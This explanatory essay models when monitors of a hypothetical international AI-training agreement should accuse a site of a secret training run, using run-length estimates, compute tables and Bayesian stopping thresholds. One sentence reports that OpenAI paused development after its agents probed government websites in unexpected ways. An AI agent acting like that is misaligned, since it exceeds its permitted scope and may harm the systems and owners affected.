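Epoch AI also estimates an economic ceiling on run length. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. A later start leaves less time for computing, but the developer can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve together at a continuous rate g, the useful work done in a run of length T is proportional to

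T · e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months. The confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the trend since 2020, frontier runs would reach the ceiling around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

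The nine-month figure is a ceiling rather than a forecast, because a developer in a hurry to release a product would choose a shorter run. It also depends on progress that an agreement might stop. If restrictions on research stopped algorithmic progress while chips kept improving, the same formula would give a ceiling of 40 months. A monitor therefore shouldn't assume that a suspected run is over after nine months.

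The run-by-run list ends in July 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is indirect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can therefore add chips instead of lengthening their training runs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish how long each new generation of models takes from the start of training to readiness for release. Monitors would then have better figures for lawful runs, although a model may not be ready for release until well after its training ends.

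### Runs that finish before a procedure can start

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². It also limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common AI chip), which they estimate would complete 10²² operations in about a week.

An unapproved run of that size could finish before most official procedures had begun. Under the same draft, operators give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their register of clusters every 90 days, which is long enough for a dozen such runs.

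A week is close to the minimum, because the chips would have to run at full speed to finish that quickly. Each H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them need 7.3 days for 10²² operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the main stage of training uses 15% to 35% of peak speed, and the table uses 35%.

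| Operations | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (needs approval above this) | 3 weeks | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (banned above this) | 5.7 years | 33 days | 8 hours |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) | 2,000 years | 32 years | 117 days |

The limit on unmonitored clusters makes a banned run on them impractically slow. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, an operator could cross the legal limit overnight, too quickly for an accusation to prevent it. For such sites, the draft relies on having inspectors present before training starts. Evidence thresholds that change from week to week are useful only for runs that last weeks, such as one on a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips or a much larger run at a declared site.

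### What blurs the date?

A simple formula gives the finish date:

finish = start + W / (N × f × u),

where W is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, f the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the operator achieves. A monitor may be wrong about every term except f.

Suppose the monitor suspects a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on 20,000 H100s at 30% of peak speed. The formula gives 98 days. The table shows how long the run would take if the real number of chips is half or twice the estimate, and the time left on day 40.

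| Actual number of chips | Length of run | Time left on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 195 days | 155 days |
| 20,000 | 98 days | 58 days |
| 40,000 | 49 days | 9 days |

If the monitor counts only half the chips in use, it overestimates the time left by a factor of more than six. It would believe it had nearly two months when it was already too late for a response that takes three weeks. If it counts too many chips, it has more time than it thinks, and the main danger is that it makes an accusation too early, on less evidence than it could have had.

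Even with an exact chip count, the end date would be uncertain. With 20,000 chips, Denain and Wu's range for utilization implies a run of 84 to 195 days. Epoch AI also believes that developers can add newly acquired chips during a run, which would shorten it. Doubling the number of chips on day 49 of a 98-day run, for example, would end it around day 73.

The start is hard to identify because a busy site may be doing something other than a final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The shares for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. These figures are shares of each company's spending, so they don't give the share of operations at any single site.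 Still, a rise in a site's electricity use could easily mark the start of experiments. If a monitor mistook four weeks of experiments for the beginning of the run, it would expect the run to end four weeks too early.

Even a developer's own schedule can slip. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who moved the start of the company's next run from November to January to improve security and alignment. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI paused development twice within three months, the second time after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. An outside monitor could mistake a pause for the end of a run.

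The end of a training run is also unclear. Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow the main stage, called pretraining, as part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Denain and Wu assume that this stage uses a much smaller share of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does, so the same number of operations takes longer. The monitor should count down to the end of pretraining if the pretrained model is already dangerous or if the operator could do the later stages at another site.

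The total amount of work, W, may be the hardest term to estimate when the harm depends on what the model can do. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, using about one-fiftieth as many operations. An operator with a similar advantage could reach in about two days the capability a monitor expected from a 98-day run. Past progress is also a weaker guide than it used to be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed set of data from the company's codebase. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A monitor that used the older trend to date the danger would probably expect it too late.

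### The slower clock of an agreement

A monitor that loses track of one run may still have time to respond to the wider violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much. Two countries agree to pause AI development, with one of them six months ahead. The follower then resumes in secret while the leader stays paused. The response in this model is that the leader restarts its own program, not that anyone switches off the follower's machines. The leader restarts while still ahead if

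min{D + ℓ, R} < T_catch,

where D is the detection delay, ℓ the response time, R the time until the pause was due to end anyway and T_catch the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level. If the pause has long enough to run, detection delay plus response time must be shorter than the catch-up time.

At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the six-month lag. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so they contribute less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to rely more on its own, slower research.

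The catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Neither country's models improve, but both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore starts from the same model level with more chips.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Time left for detection if the response takes two months |
|---|---|---|
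| 0 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 8.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 6.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 3.74 months |

An inspectorate that takes ten months to detect cheating could be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later, the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time the cheating was detected.

Gan then asks how long the two countries would keep paying for enough monitoring. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m a month, it catches a secret advance within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A shorter window therefore requires a higher m to deter cheating, which costs more. In the example, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter the follower, because being caught leads to a race that both sides would rather avoid. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed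 costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

With an immediate response, the agreement lasts until month 18.9. It ends at month 14.8 if the response takes one month and at month 10.9 if it takes two, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost.

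Rivals have less time when they are more evenly matched: a follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement could never start. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so Gan's six-month lag is at the short end of that range.

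The dates deserve little weight, because Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, although in the same calibration a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced level first. The assumed growth in computing power may also be too fast. If installed computing power doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI finds for new capacity, research capacity in the model would double every 18 months instead of every 12, and the catch-up time would shrink more slowly. More important for a monitor, the model includes no false accusations, so it can show how quickly an agreement must respond but not how much evidence it should require.

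The catch-up time changes so little during a single case that the monitor can treat it as fixed while working on one site. Around the end of the first year, the catch-up time falls by about a quarter of a month each month. Over the 57 days that the monitor had to decide about the 98-day run, it would fall by about two weeks, while the time left to decide would fall to zero. The people who design the agreement do need to account for the decline, because a procedure that takes nine months from violation to response would be adequate at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

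Growing computing power also shortens individual runs. If the suspected site doubled its chips along with everyone else, the next run of the same size would take 49 days instead of 98. In Gan's model, a secret advance is a whole research program, probably with many runs. A monitor that misses one run may therefore get another chance, unless the missed run produces the dangerous model.

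## How does the threshold move week by week when only a real violation has a deadline?

In October 1997, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon. But they didn't know whether those years had begun, as the presidential commission on Iraq intelligence recounts in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005). After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq hadn't tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, which meant the five to seven years had never begun.

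A monitor that suspects a secret training run may be in the same position. If the run is real, it will finish at some point, so waiting is dangerous, but if there is no run, there is no deadline and the monitor loses nothing by waiting. Frazier and Yu assume instead that the deadline arrives whether or not the suspicion is true, as in the earlier example of a site openly training a model.

### What another week costs

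Suppose that watching is free. Waiting a week does harm only if there is a run, which has probability p, and the run finishes that week, which then has probability h. The loss in that case is L, so the expected cost of the week is

p × h × L.

Suppose a false accusation loses 100 units, a missed violation loses 400, and the weekly hazard is 12.5%. The expected loss from waiting another week is then half a unit at a posterior of 1%, 5 units at 10%, and 18 units at 36%. A monitor with a faint suspicion therefore loses little by waiting, whereas a fixed weekly fee would be the same however strong the suspicion.

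*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2026) covers both kinds of delay penalty. Sequential testing usually has a fixed penalty per unit of time. In quickest detection, where an observer watches for a change such as a machine developing a fault, the penalty is proportional to the posterior probability of the change, because delay is harmful only once the change has happened. Liang proves that with continuous evidence, a larger delay penalty shrinks the waiting region in either problem. The monitor's penalty has the quickest-detection form, but time passing without a finished model lowers the probability of a run, whereas the passing of time alone raises the probability of a machine fault, because a sound machine may develop one later.

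### The rule with one look left

Suppose the monitor can see one more weekly sign before making its final decision. The sign is positive with probability s₁ if there is a run and s₀ if there isn't. The monitor plans to accuse if the sign is positive and do nothing if it is negative.

If there is no run, this plan leads to a false accusation with probability s₀. If there is a run, the plan can fail because the sign is negative, which has probability 1 − s₁, or because the sign is positive but the run has already finished, which has probability s₁h. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of

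(1 − p)As₀ + pL[(1 − s₁) + s₁h].

Accusing now has an expected loss of A(1 − p). Accusing now is better when

p/(1 − p) > (A/L) × (1 − s₀) / ((1 − s₁) + s₁h).

The factor A/L is the terminal threshold expressed as odds. The numerator, 1 − s₀, is the chance that the next sign would clear an innocent operator, which is the benefit of waiting. The denominator is the chance that a guilty operator would escape if the monitor waited. As the hazard rises, the denominator grows and the threshold falls.

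The monitor should never accuse at odds below A/L, even when the formula gives a lower threshold, because doing nothing would have a lower expected loss. The terminal threshold is therefore a floor, which the formula reaches when h = 1 − s₀/s₁. With signs that are right 70% of the time, that is a hazard of 57%, above which the last look isn't worth waiting for. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold with one look left is 36.8% at a hazard of zero, 31.1% at 12.5%, 21.2% at 50%, and 20% at any hazard above 57%.

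### Eight possible finish weeks

Suppose that the monitor has watched a site since week 1, and that a real run would be equally likely to reach its deadline in each of weeks 9 to 16. The deadline may come before training ends. The monitor loses nothing by looking, and the signs are right 70% of the time.

Backward induction starts from week 16. A real run that is still going will certainly finish that week, before another sign can help, so the terminal threshold applies. At the start of week 15 the hazard is 50%, and the one-look formula gives the threshold. The formula is also exact for weeks 13 and 14, because a monitor at the threshold that then sees a negative sign has too little time left for later signs to justify an accusation. Before week 13, the monitor might still accuse after a negative sign if later signs were positive. This makes a look worth more, so the threshold is higher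 than the formula gives. At the start of week 9, the formula gives 31.1% and the correct threshold is 35.9%.

| Start of week | Hazard that week | Threshold if L = A | Threshold if L = 4A | Threshold if L = 10A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12.5% | 69.1% | 35.9% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 67.2% | 33.8% | 17.0% |
| 11 | 16.7% | 65.0% | 31.7% | 15.7% |
| 12 | 20% | 62.6% | 29.5% | 14.3% |
| 13 | 25% | 59.6% | 26.9% | 12.8% |
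| 14 | 33.3% | 56.8% | 24.7% | 11.6% |
| 15 | 50% | 51.9% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| 16 | 100% | 50% | 20% | 9.1% |

Suppose L = 4A and a false accusation carries a loss of 100 units. At the start of week 9, a monitor with a posterior of 30% has an expected loss of 70 units if it accuses and 60 if it waits and then follows the table. At the start of week 12, the same posterior is enough to accuse.

Before week 9, accusing is never better than waiting, because looks carry no penalty and the run can't finish yet. The two are equally good if the posterior is at least 56.7% at the start of week 8, or 75.3% at the start of week 7, because the signs that arrive before week 9 then can't change the decision.

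In odds, every threshold in the table is the terminal threshold A/L times a number that depends only on the week and the quality of the signs. That number falls from 2.24 at the start of week 9 to 1 at the start of week 16, so the odds needed for an accusation fall by about 55%, whether a missed run is as bad as a false accusation or ten times as bad. Doubling L halves the odds needed in every week, so people who disagree about L would set the whole schedule higher or lower.

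The threshold depends on how many possible finish weeks are left, so the table also covers shorter windows. With L = 4A, the threshold starts at 26.9% for a four-week window, the same as in week 13, and at 21.2% for a two-week window. For a twelve-week window, it would start at about 43%, because the chance of a finish in the first week is only one in twelve.

A narrow window therefore starts with a lower threshold, but the monitor isn't worse off, because it can gather more evidence before the window opens, while there is no risk of the run finishing. Suppose the posterior is 20% at the start of week 9. The monitor's expected loss is 52 units if a real run could finish in any of weeks 9 to 16, but 40 units if the monitor knows the run could finish only in weeks 11 to 14, even though the average finish date is the same.

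### Quiet weeks are evidence of innocence

Suppose the monitor would notice if a run finished, because the site's electricity use would drop or a new model would appear. A week in which nothing finishes has probability 1 if there is no run and 1 − h if there is one, where h is the probability that an ongoing run finishes that week. The likelihood ratio of a quiet week is therefore 1 − h, and the monitor should multiply the odds of guilt by that number.

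The thresholds in the table apply to a posterior that includes this evidence. If a real run had an equal chance of finishing in each of the eight weeks, the factor is 7/8 for week 9, 6/7 for week 10, and so on. By the start of week 16, the product of these factors is 1/8. If a monitor starts week 9 at 30% and then sees equal numbers of positive and negative signs, its posterior should fall to 17.6% by the start of week 13 and 5.1% by the start of week 16, which is faster than the threshold falls.

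The next table converts each threshold for L = 4A into the evidence the monitor needs from the weekly signs alone. The last column is for a monitor that began the whole case at 10%.

| Start of week | Chance that a real run is still going | Threshold, counting quiet weeks | Same threshold, from signs alone | Net positive signs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 2 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 33.8% | 36.9% | 2 |
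| 11 | 75% | 31.7% | 38.2% | 3 |
| 12 | 62.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 3 |
| 13 | 50% | 26.9% | 42.4% | 3 |
| 14 | 37.5% | 24.7% | 46.7% | 3 |
| 15 | 25% | 21.2% | 51.9% | 3 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 20% | 66.7% | 4 |

The threshold falls by almost half, yet the monitor needs twice as many net positive signs at the end as at the beginning. An accusation in week 16 can prevent harm only if a run is still going, and seven out of eight real runs would have finished by then. The monitor's standard drops sharply once, when the window opens. Two net positive signs don't justify acting in week 8, but they do in week 9.

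A monitor that adopts the falling schedule but ignores the quiet weeks can make an accusation that the full evidence doesn't support. Suppose it starts with a prior of 10% and has two net positive signs at the start of week 16. The signs alone give a posterior of 37.7%, above the threshold of 20%, but including seven quiet weeks lowers the posterior to 7%. At 7%, an accusation has an expected loss of 93 units, compared with 28 for closing the file.

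If the monitor wouldn't notice a finished run, it should still follow the same rule about signs, because Campbell and colleagues show that seeing the deadline pass doesn't change the best plan. In this case the posterior for guilt doesn't fall with each quiet week, and the monitor should compare it with the rising thresholds in the fourth column. The last threshold, 66.7%, comes from the earlier formula A/(A + sL) with s = 1/8. Either method is correct, but a monitor that both lowers the posterior for quiet weeks and raises the threshold counts the same fact twice.

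In general, the factor for a quiet period is the chance of that much quiet if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance if it is false. *Stopping problems with an unknown state* derives this for continuous evidence. If the site might be running a lawful project with its own finish date, quiet is weaker evidence of innocence, and if both kinds of project are equally likely to finish each week, quiet is not evidence either way. *The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (2022) makes the same kind of adjustment for an owner who is unsure whether there is a fraudster who could seize all the owner's remaining resources at once. The owner's belief that the fraudster exists takes into account that no seizure has happened yet.

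Investigators may resist treating a quiet week as evidence of innocence. *Case Study: Iraq* describes analysts who remembered Iraq's earlier deceptions and read contradictory information as a sign of further concealment, until almost nothing could have disproved their theory. The monitor can account for possible concealment by estimating the share of finished runs it would notice. If it would notice only half, the first quiet week at a hazard of 12.5% multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.94 rather than 0.875. The possibility of concealment makes a quiet week weaker evidence of innocence but never turns it into evidence of guilt.

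The operator can also respond to being watched. *How to detect a salami slicer* (2020) models a possible fraudster who steals gradually and chooses how fast. The victim sees only a noisy account balance and can pay a fixed amount to shut the fraudster out. As with the monitor, waiting is harmful only if the fraudster exists. But the quality of the victim's evidence depends on how fast the fraudster chooses to steal. The table assumes an operator that neither changes its schedule nor tampers with the signs.

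### A response time of three weeks

If an order to stop takes three weeks to work, the monitor must decide three weeks earlier. The schedule for L = 4A then falls from 35.9% at the start of week 6 to 20% at the start of week 13. These thresholds now apply to the probability that there is a run and that an order given today would stop it in time, so the probability of guilt has to be higher.

At the start of week 13, a real run that is still going could finish in any of weeks 13 to 16. An order given then would take effect at the start of week 16, in time to stop the run in only one of those four cases. An accusation is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, because A/(A + L/4) is 1/2 when L is 4A. The threshold is 36%, 37% and 38% in weeks 6, 7 and 8, and about 40% from week 9 to week 12.

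A monitor that responds slowly should barely lower its threshold for guilt once the window opens, and should raise it at the end. It decides before some of the quiet weeks that lowered the posterior in the original schedule, so it has to allow for them in the threshold instead.

### When the deadline depends on the truth

Campbell and colleagues solve a general version of this problem for continuous evidence. Their main example, adapted from *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, is a company interviewing a job candidate who may be strong or weak. The candidate may accept another offer at any time, and a strong candidate is likely to do so sooner. The company gains if it hires a strong candidate, loses if it hires a weak one, and neither gains nor loses if the candidate goes elsewhere. In the monitor's case, a real run corresponds to a strong candidate and an accusation to a job offer.

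The company never gains by rejecting a candidate early. If a plan sometimes rejects before the last date, the company could instead keep the candidate waiting and reject on the last date. The result would be the same, because a rejected candidate brings neither a gain nor a loss on any date. If the company also allowed itself to change its mind while waiting, it could do as well or better. The monitor likewise has no reason to close a file while watching is free. The earlier examples had two thresholds that moved toward each other, but here only the action threshold remains until the last date.

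Adding even a small loss for each look restores the closing threshold. With A = 100, L = 400 and a loss of 1 unit per look, the monitor at the start of week 15 should close the file below 18.2%, accuse above 20.9%, and wait in between. At 5 units per look, the waiting region disappears that week.

Campbell and colleagues find that the threshold on the posterior from the signal alone needn't move steadily in either direction. They prove a weaker result about

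log [ (c₁(t)/c₀(t)) × b(t)/(1 − b(t)) ],

where b(t) is that threshold, c₁(t) is the gain from a correct acceptance at time t, and c₀(t) is the loss from a mistaken one, each multiplied by the chance that the offer is still open. This adjusted threshold never rises if c₀ and the ratio c₁/c₀ both shrink at rates that stay the same or speed up. For the monitor, c₀ is the constant A, and c₁ is L times the chance that a real run is still going, so the condition is that the hazard never falls. The adjusted threshold is then equivalent to the one that counts quiet weeks, and the unadjusted threshold is the one for signs alone.

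In three of the six computed examples, the chance that the opportunity remains falls exponentially, and it falls faster for a good opportunity than for a bad one. The unadjusted threshold in these examples rises for a long time because the chance of a gain is shrinking, then drops steeply near the last date as the chances to learn more run out. In one of the three, a good opportunity has a 37% chance of lasting to the end, a bad one has a 67% chance, and the gain and the loss are equal. The threshold ends at 64.6%, although it would end at 50% if both kinds of opportunity were equally likely to last. In the monitor's example, the threshold rises to the end because so few real runs are still going by week 16.

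In another example, the unadjusted threshold never rises, because the expected loss from a mistake shrinks almost as fast as the expected gain. A monitor would be closer to this case if a false accusation did less damage over time, for example because the lawful work it would interrupt was nearly complete. The threshold jumps up if the chance of a gain drops sharply, and down if the possible loss does.

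If the hazard is constant and there is no last date, the answer is simple enough to write down. Take the hiring formula in *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, remove the discounting, and suppose that only a real run can finish. The monitor should accuse when the odds, with quiet time counted, reach

(A/L) × (1 + ω²/(2λ)),

where ω measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise and λ is the hazard per week. Better evidence raises the threshold because more is worth waiting for, and a higher hazard lowers it. If L = 4A and the evidence arrived continuously at the same average rate as the monitor's weekly signs, the threshold would be about 47% at a hazard of 12.5% a week and 35% at 25%. It stays at that level for as long as the case lasts. Each quiet week still lowers the posterior, so at a hazard of 12.5% the odds the monitor needs from signs alone grow by about 14% a week.

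### When each look has a price

Alaa and van der Schaar (2016), in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, study a similar problem with hospital patients in mind. If a patient is going to deteriorate, the crisis comes at a random time, and a prediction made after it is useless. If not, there is no deadline. Each test adds to the loss and the doctor chooses when to run it, whereas the monitor's looks follow a schedule and add no loss.

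Between tests, the doctor's belief that a crisis is coming falls slowly as long as none occurs. Alaa and van der Schaar call this "leaning towards denial" and present a proof that the belief falls on average. That isn't quite right, because a crisis would raise the belief to 100%, and with those cases included, Bayes' rule keeps the average where it started.

Because the doctor's belief changes predictably between tests, the doctor can schedule the next test as soon as the last result is in. Waiting longer may make the next result more informative, but it also raises the chance that the crisis comes before the test. A monitor that pays for each satellite image could plan its purchases the same way.

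Alaa and van der Schaar find that the waiting region shrinks with time and depends on the latest reading. If, on the same day, two patients have the same probability of an eventual crisis, the doctor should decide sooner for the one whose reading suggests a crisis soon. The monitor's schedule leaves this out because its signs indicate only whether there is a run. A sign that the run is nearly complete would raise the hazard and lower the threshold, even if the probability of guilt stayed the same.

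### Signs that share a source

All of these thresholds assume that the weekly signs are independent. The Iraq assessments show how wrong that assumption can be. Between January 2000 and September 2001, a US defense intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons facilities from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. An analyst who treated 100 such reports as independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, would have multiplied the odds by a 37-digit number.

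The commission noted that daily reports on one topic seem to confirm one another even when they all have the same source. At the time of the main 2002 estimate, three other informants, with one report each, seemed to confirm Curveball's account. The defense intelligence service had already issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, and another later withdrew the claim.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two independent investigations, so counting partly related reports as one is also a mistake. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares such rules with exact posteriors and finds that an agreeing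 source is worth more than one independent report unless its reports are completely dependent.

For the monitor, suppose that each sign after the first has a 50% chance of being a copy of the previous one, perhaps because an analyst has reused an old reading, and is otherwise fresh. The second positive in a row then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, instead of 2.33. A negative after a positive can't be a copy, so it keeps its full likelihood ratio of 3/7.

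A monitor that began at 10% and has seen two positive signs would calculate a posterior of 37.7% if it assumed the signs were independent, and it would accuse at the start of week 9. The correct posterior is 25.3%. Copying also makes the next sign less informative, which lowers the threshold from 31.1% to 25.5% when one look is left and the hazard is 12.5%. The correct posterior is just below that threshold, and the monitor has more than one look left in week 9, which can only make waiting more attractive, so it should still wait.

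Slight dependence can matter when there are many observations. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which the Bayes factor (a likelihood ratio averaged over unknown quantities) is 20.67 if the observations are independent, 13.78 if their correlation is 0.02, and 2.21 if it is 0.30. A monitor that can't estimate the correlation can still calculate how much correlation would make the evidence too weak to support an accusation.

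Quiet weeks can also share a cause, since a broken sensor would miss a finished run in every week. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sensor works perfectly and a 20% chance that it detects nothing. By the start of week 16, seven quiet weeks multiply the odds of guilt by 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.3, rather than by the 1/8 that would apply if the sensor were known to work. The monitor should therefore be less confident that the operator is innocent, but it has no stronger reason to order the machines stopped, because only one real run in eight would still be going.

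## Should an AI agreement let its standard of proof fall as a run nears completion?

In early December 2026, no agreement with verified limits on AI training was in force. Negotiators can still decide how much evidence to require before a response, and whether that amount should change as a suspected run nears its end.

The United States and China have agreed to something much looser. After a September summit in Washington, they said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. In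 mid-November, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

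Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None limits the size of a training run. The government will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

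Even willing governments couldn't yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centers compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think five years of serious effort would make this possible. They rate a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as impossible to verify today and only "maybe" possible after the same five years.

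### What the published designs require before a response

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects a violation notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. (The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.) If that doesn't settle the matter, the agreement's council can call a challenge inspection on the basis of "credible information", and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Each country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.

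If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. A government may also take Protective Actions on its own if there is "credible evidence" of a prohibited attempt to build superintelligence, and the council reviews its action.

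The draft thus uses almost the same words for the evidence that justifies an inspection as for the evidence that justifies a military strike, and gives no probability for either. But it presumes that any unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the monitor has to show only that such a run exists.

The draft also relaxes its procedure under time pressure. Protective Actions are a last resort, to be tried after measures such as sanctions, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Any run close to completion is time-sensitive, so the exception would probably cover most cases in which a government was considering force. The government could then skip the earlier steps, but the draft doesn't specify how much evidence it would still need.

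Other papers do not settle what should trigger a response. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals by whether they find hidden chips, track new ones or control known ones. It stops at detection and leaves triggers and the settling of disputes between governments to later research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) identifies two kinds of response in the existing literature. One is ordinary international pressure, through sanctions or the UN Security Council. In the other, governments hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt computation by withholding them. Shared keys could cut the response time to almost nothing, but governments would still have to agree how sure they must be before withholding one.

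### The case for a falling standard

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. Daley argues that if monitors detect a prohibited run only after the operator has trained and copied the model, the agreement provides "information, not a warning". Daley proposes checks during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences rather than a falling standard of proof. But the same argument counts against any fixed standard that the available evidence can't meet in time.

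Take the eight-week window from the previous section, where a false accusation is a loss of 100 units and a missed violation a loss of 400. Suppose a monitor opens its file when the window opens, at a posterior of 10%, and the agreement requires 90% before anyone acts. Even seven positive signs in seven weeks would raise the posterior to only 84%, because seven quiet weeks count in the operator's favor. The monitor can therefore never act, and the expected loss is 40 units, the same as with no monitor. With the best falling schedule, the expected loss is 32.1 units.

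This argues strongly against a very high standard, but less strongly for one that changes every week. If the monitor instead accuses in any week when it has three net positive signs, its expected loss is 32.4 units. Each rule stops about three in ten real runs. The fixed rule does so well because the evidence needed from the signs changes little once quiet weeks are counted. In the earlier example with three looks and equal losses, a fixed threshold of 70% also has an expected loss only 1.3 units above the best falling one. Negotiators who dislike a moving standard could therefore choose a fixed one and lose little, as long as the evidence can reach it in time.

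### Objections to lowering the standard

At the last-week threshold of 20%, four out of five borderline accusations are against innocent parties. The overall share is lower, at 57% in the eight-week example, because many accusations clear the threshold by a wide margin.

The assumed losses may leave out part of the harm from a false accusation, which hurts the operator and also gives governments a reason to abandon the agreement. Suppose each false accusation has a 5% chance of ending the agreement, and that losing the agreement would be ten times as bad as missing one run. This adds half of L (the loss from a missed run) to A (the loss from a false accusation), and raises the last-week threshold from 20% to 43%. An agreement that is still fragile should therefore require more evidence before an accusation than one that could survive a few mistakes.

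A falling standard also gives the monitor a reason to claim that the run will finish sooner than it believes. In the eight-week example, a monitor that pretends the first week is the last can accuse at 20% instead of 35.9%, though no lower. To reduce the temptation further, the agreement could have a technical body estimate the finish date from chip counts and a formula fixed in advance, before it sees the rest of the evidence. If a monitor claims a 50% chance of completion this week and the week passes quietly, it must also halve the odds of guilt. That discourages repeated false alarms, but not a single false alarm followed by an immediate accusation.

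The parties may also disagree about how much proof is enough, as they did over nuclear testing. By early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and Washington was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of a full ban also had a real technical worry, that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and they could emphasize the assumptions that made this look easiest.

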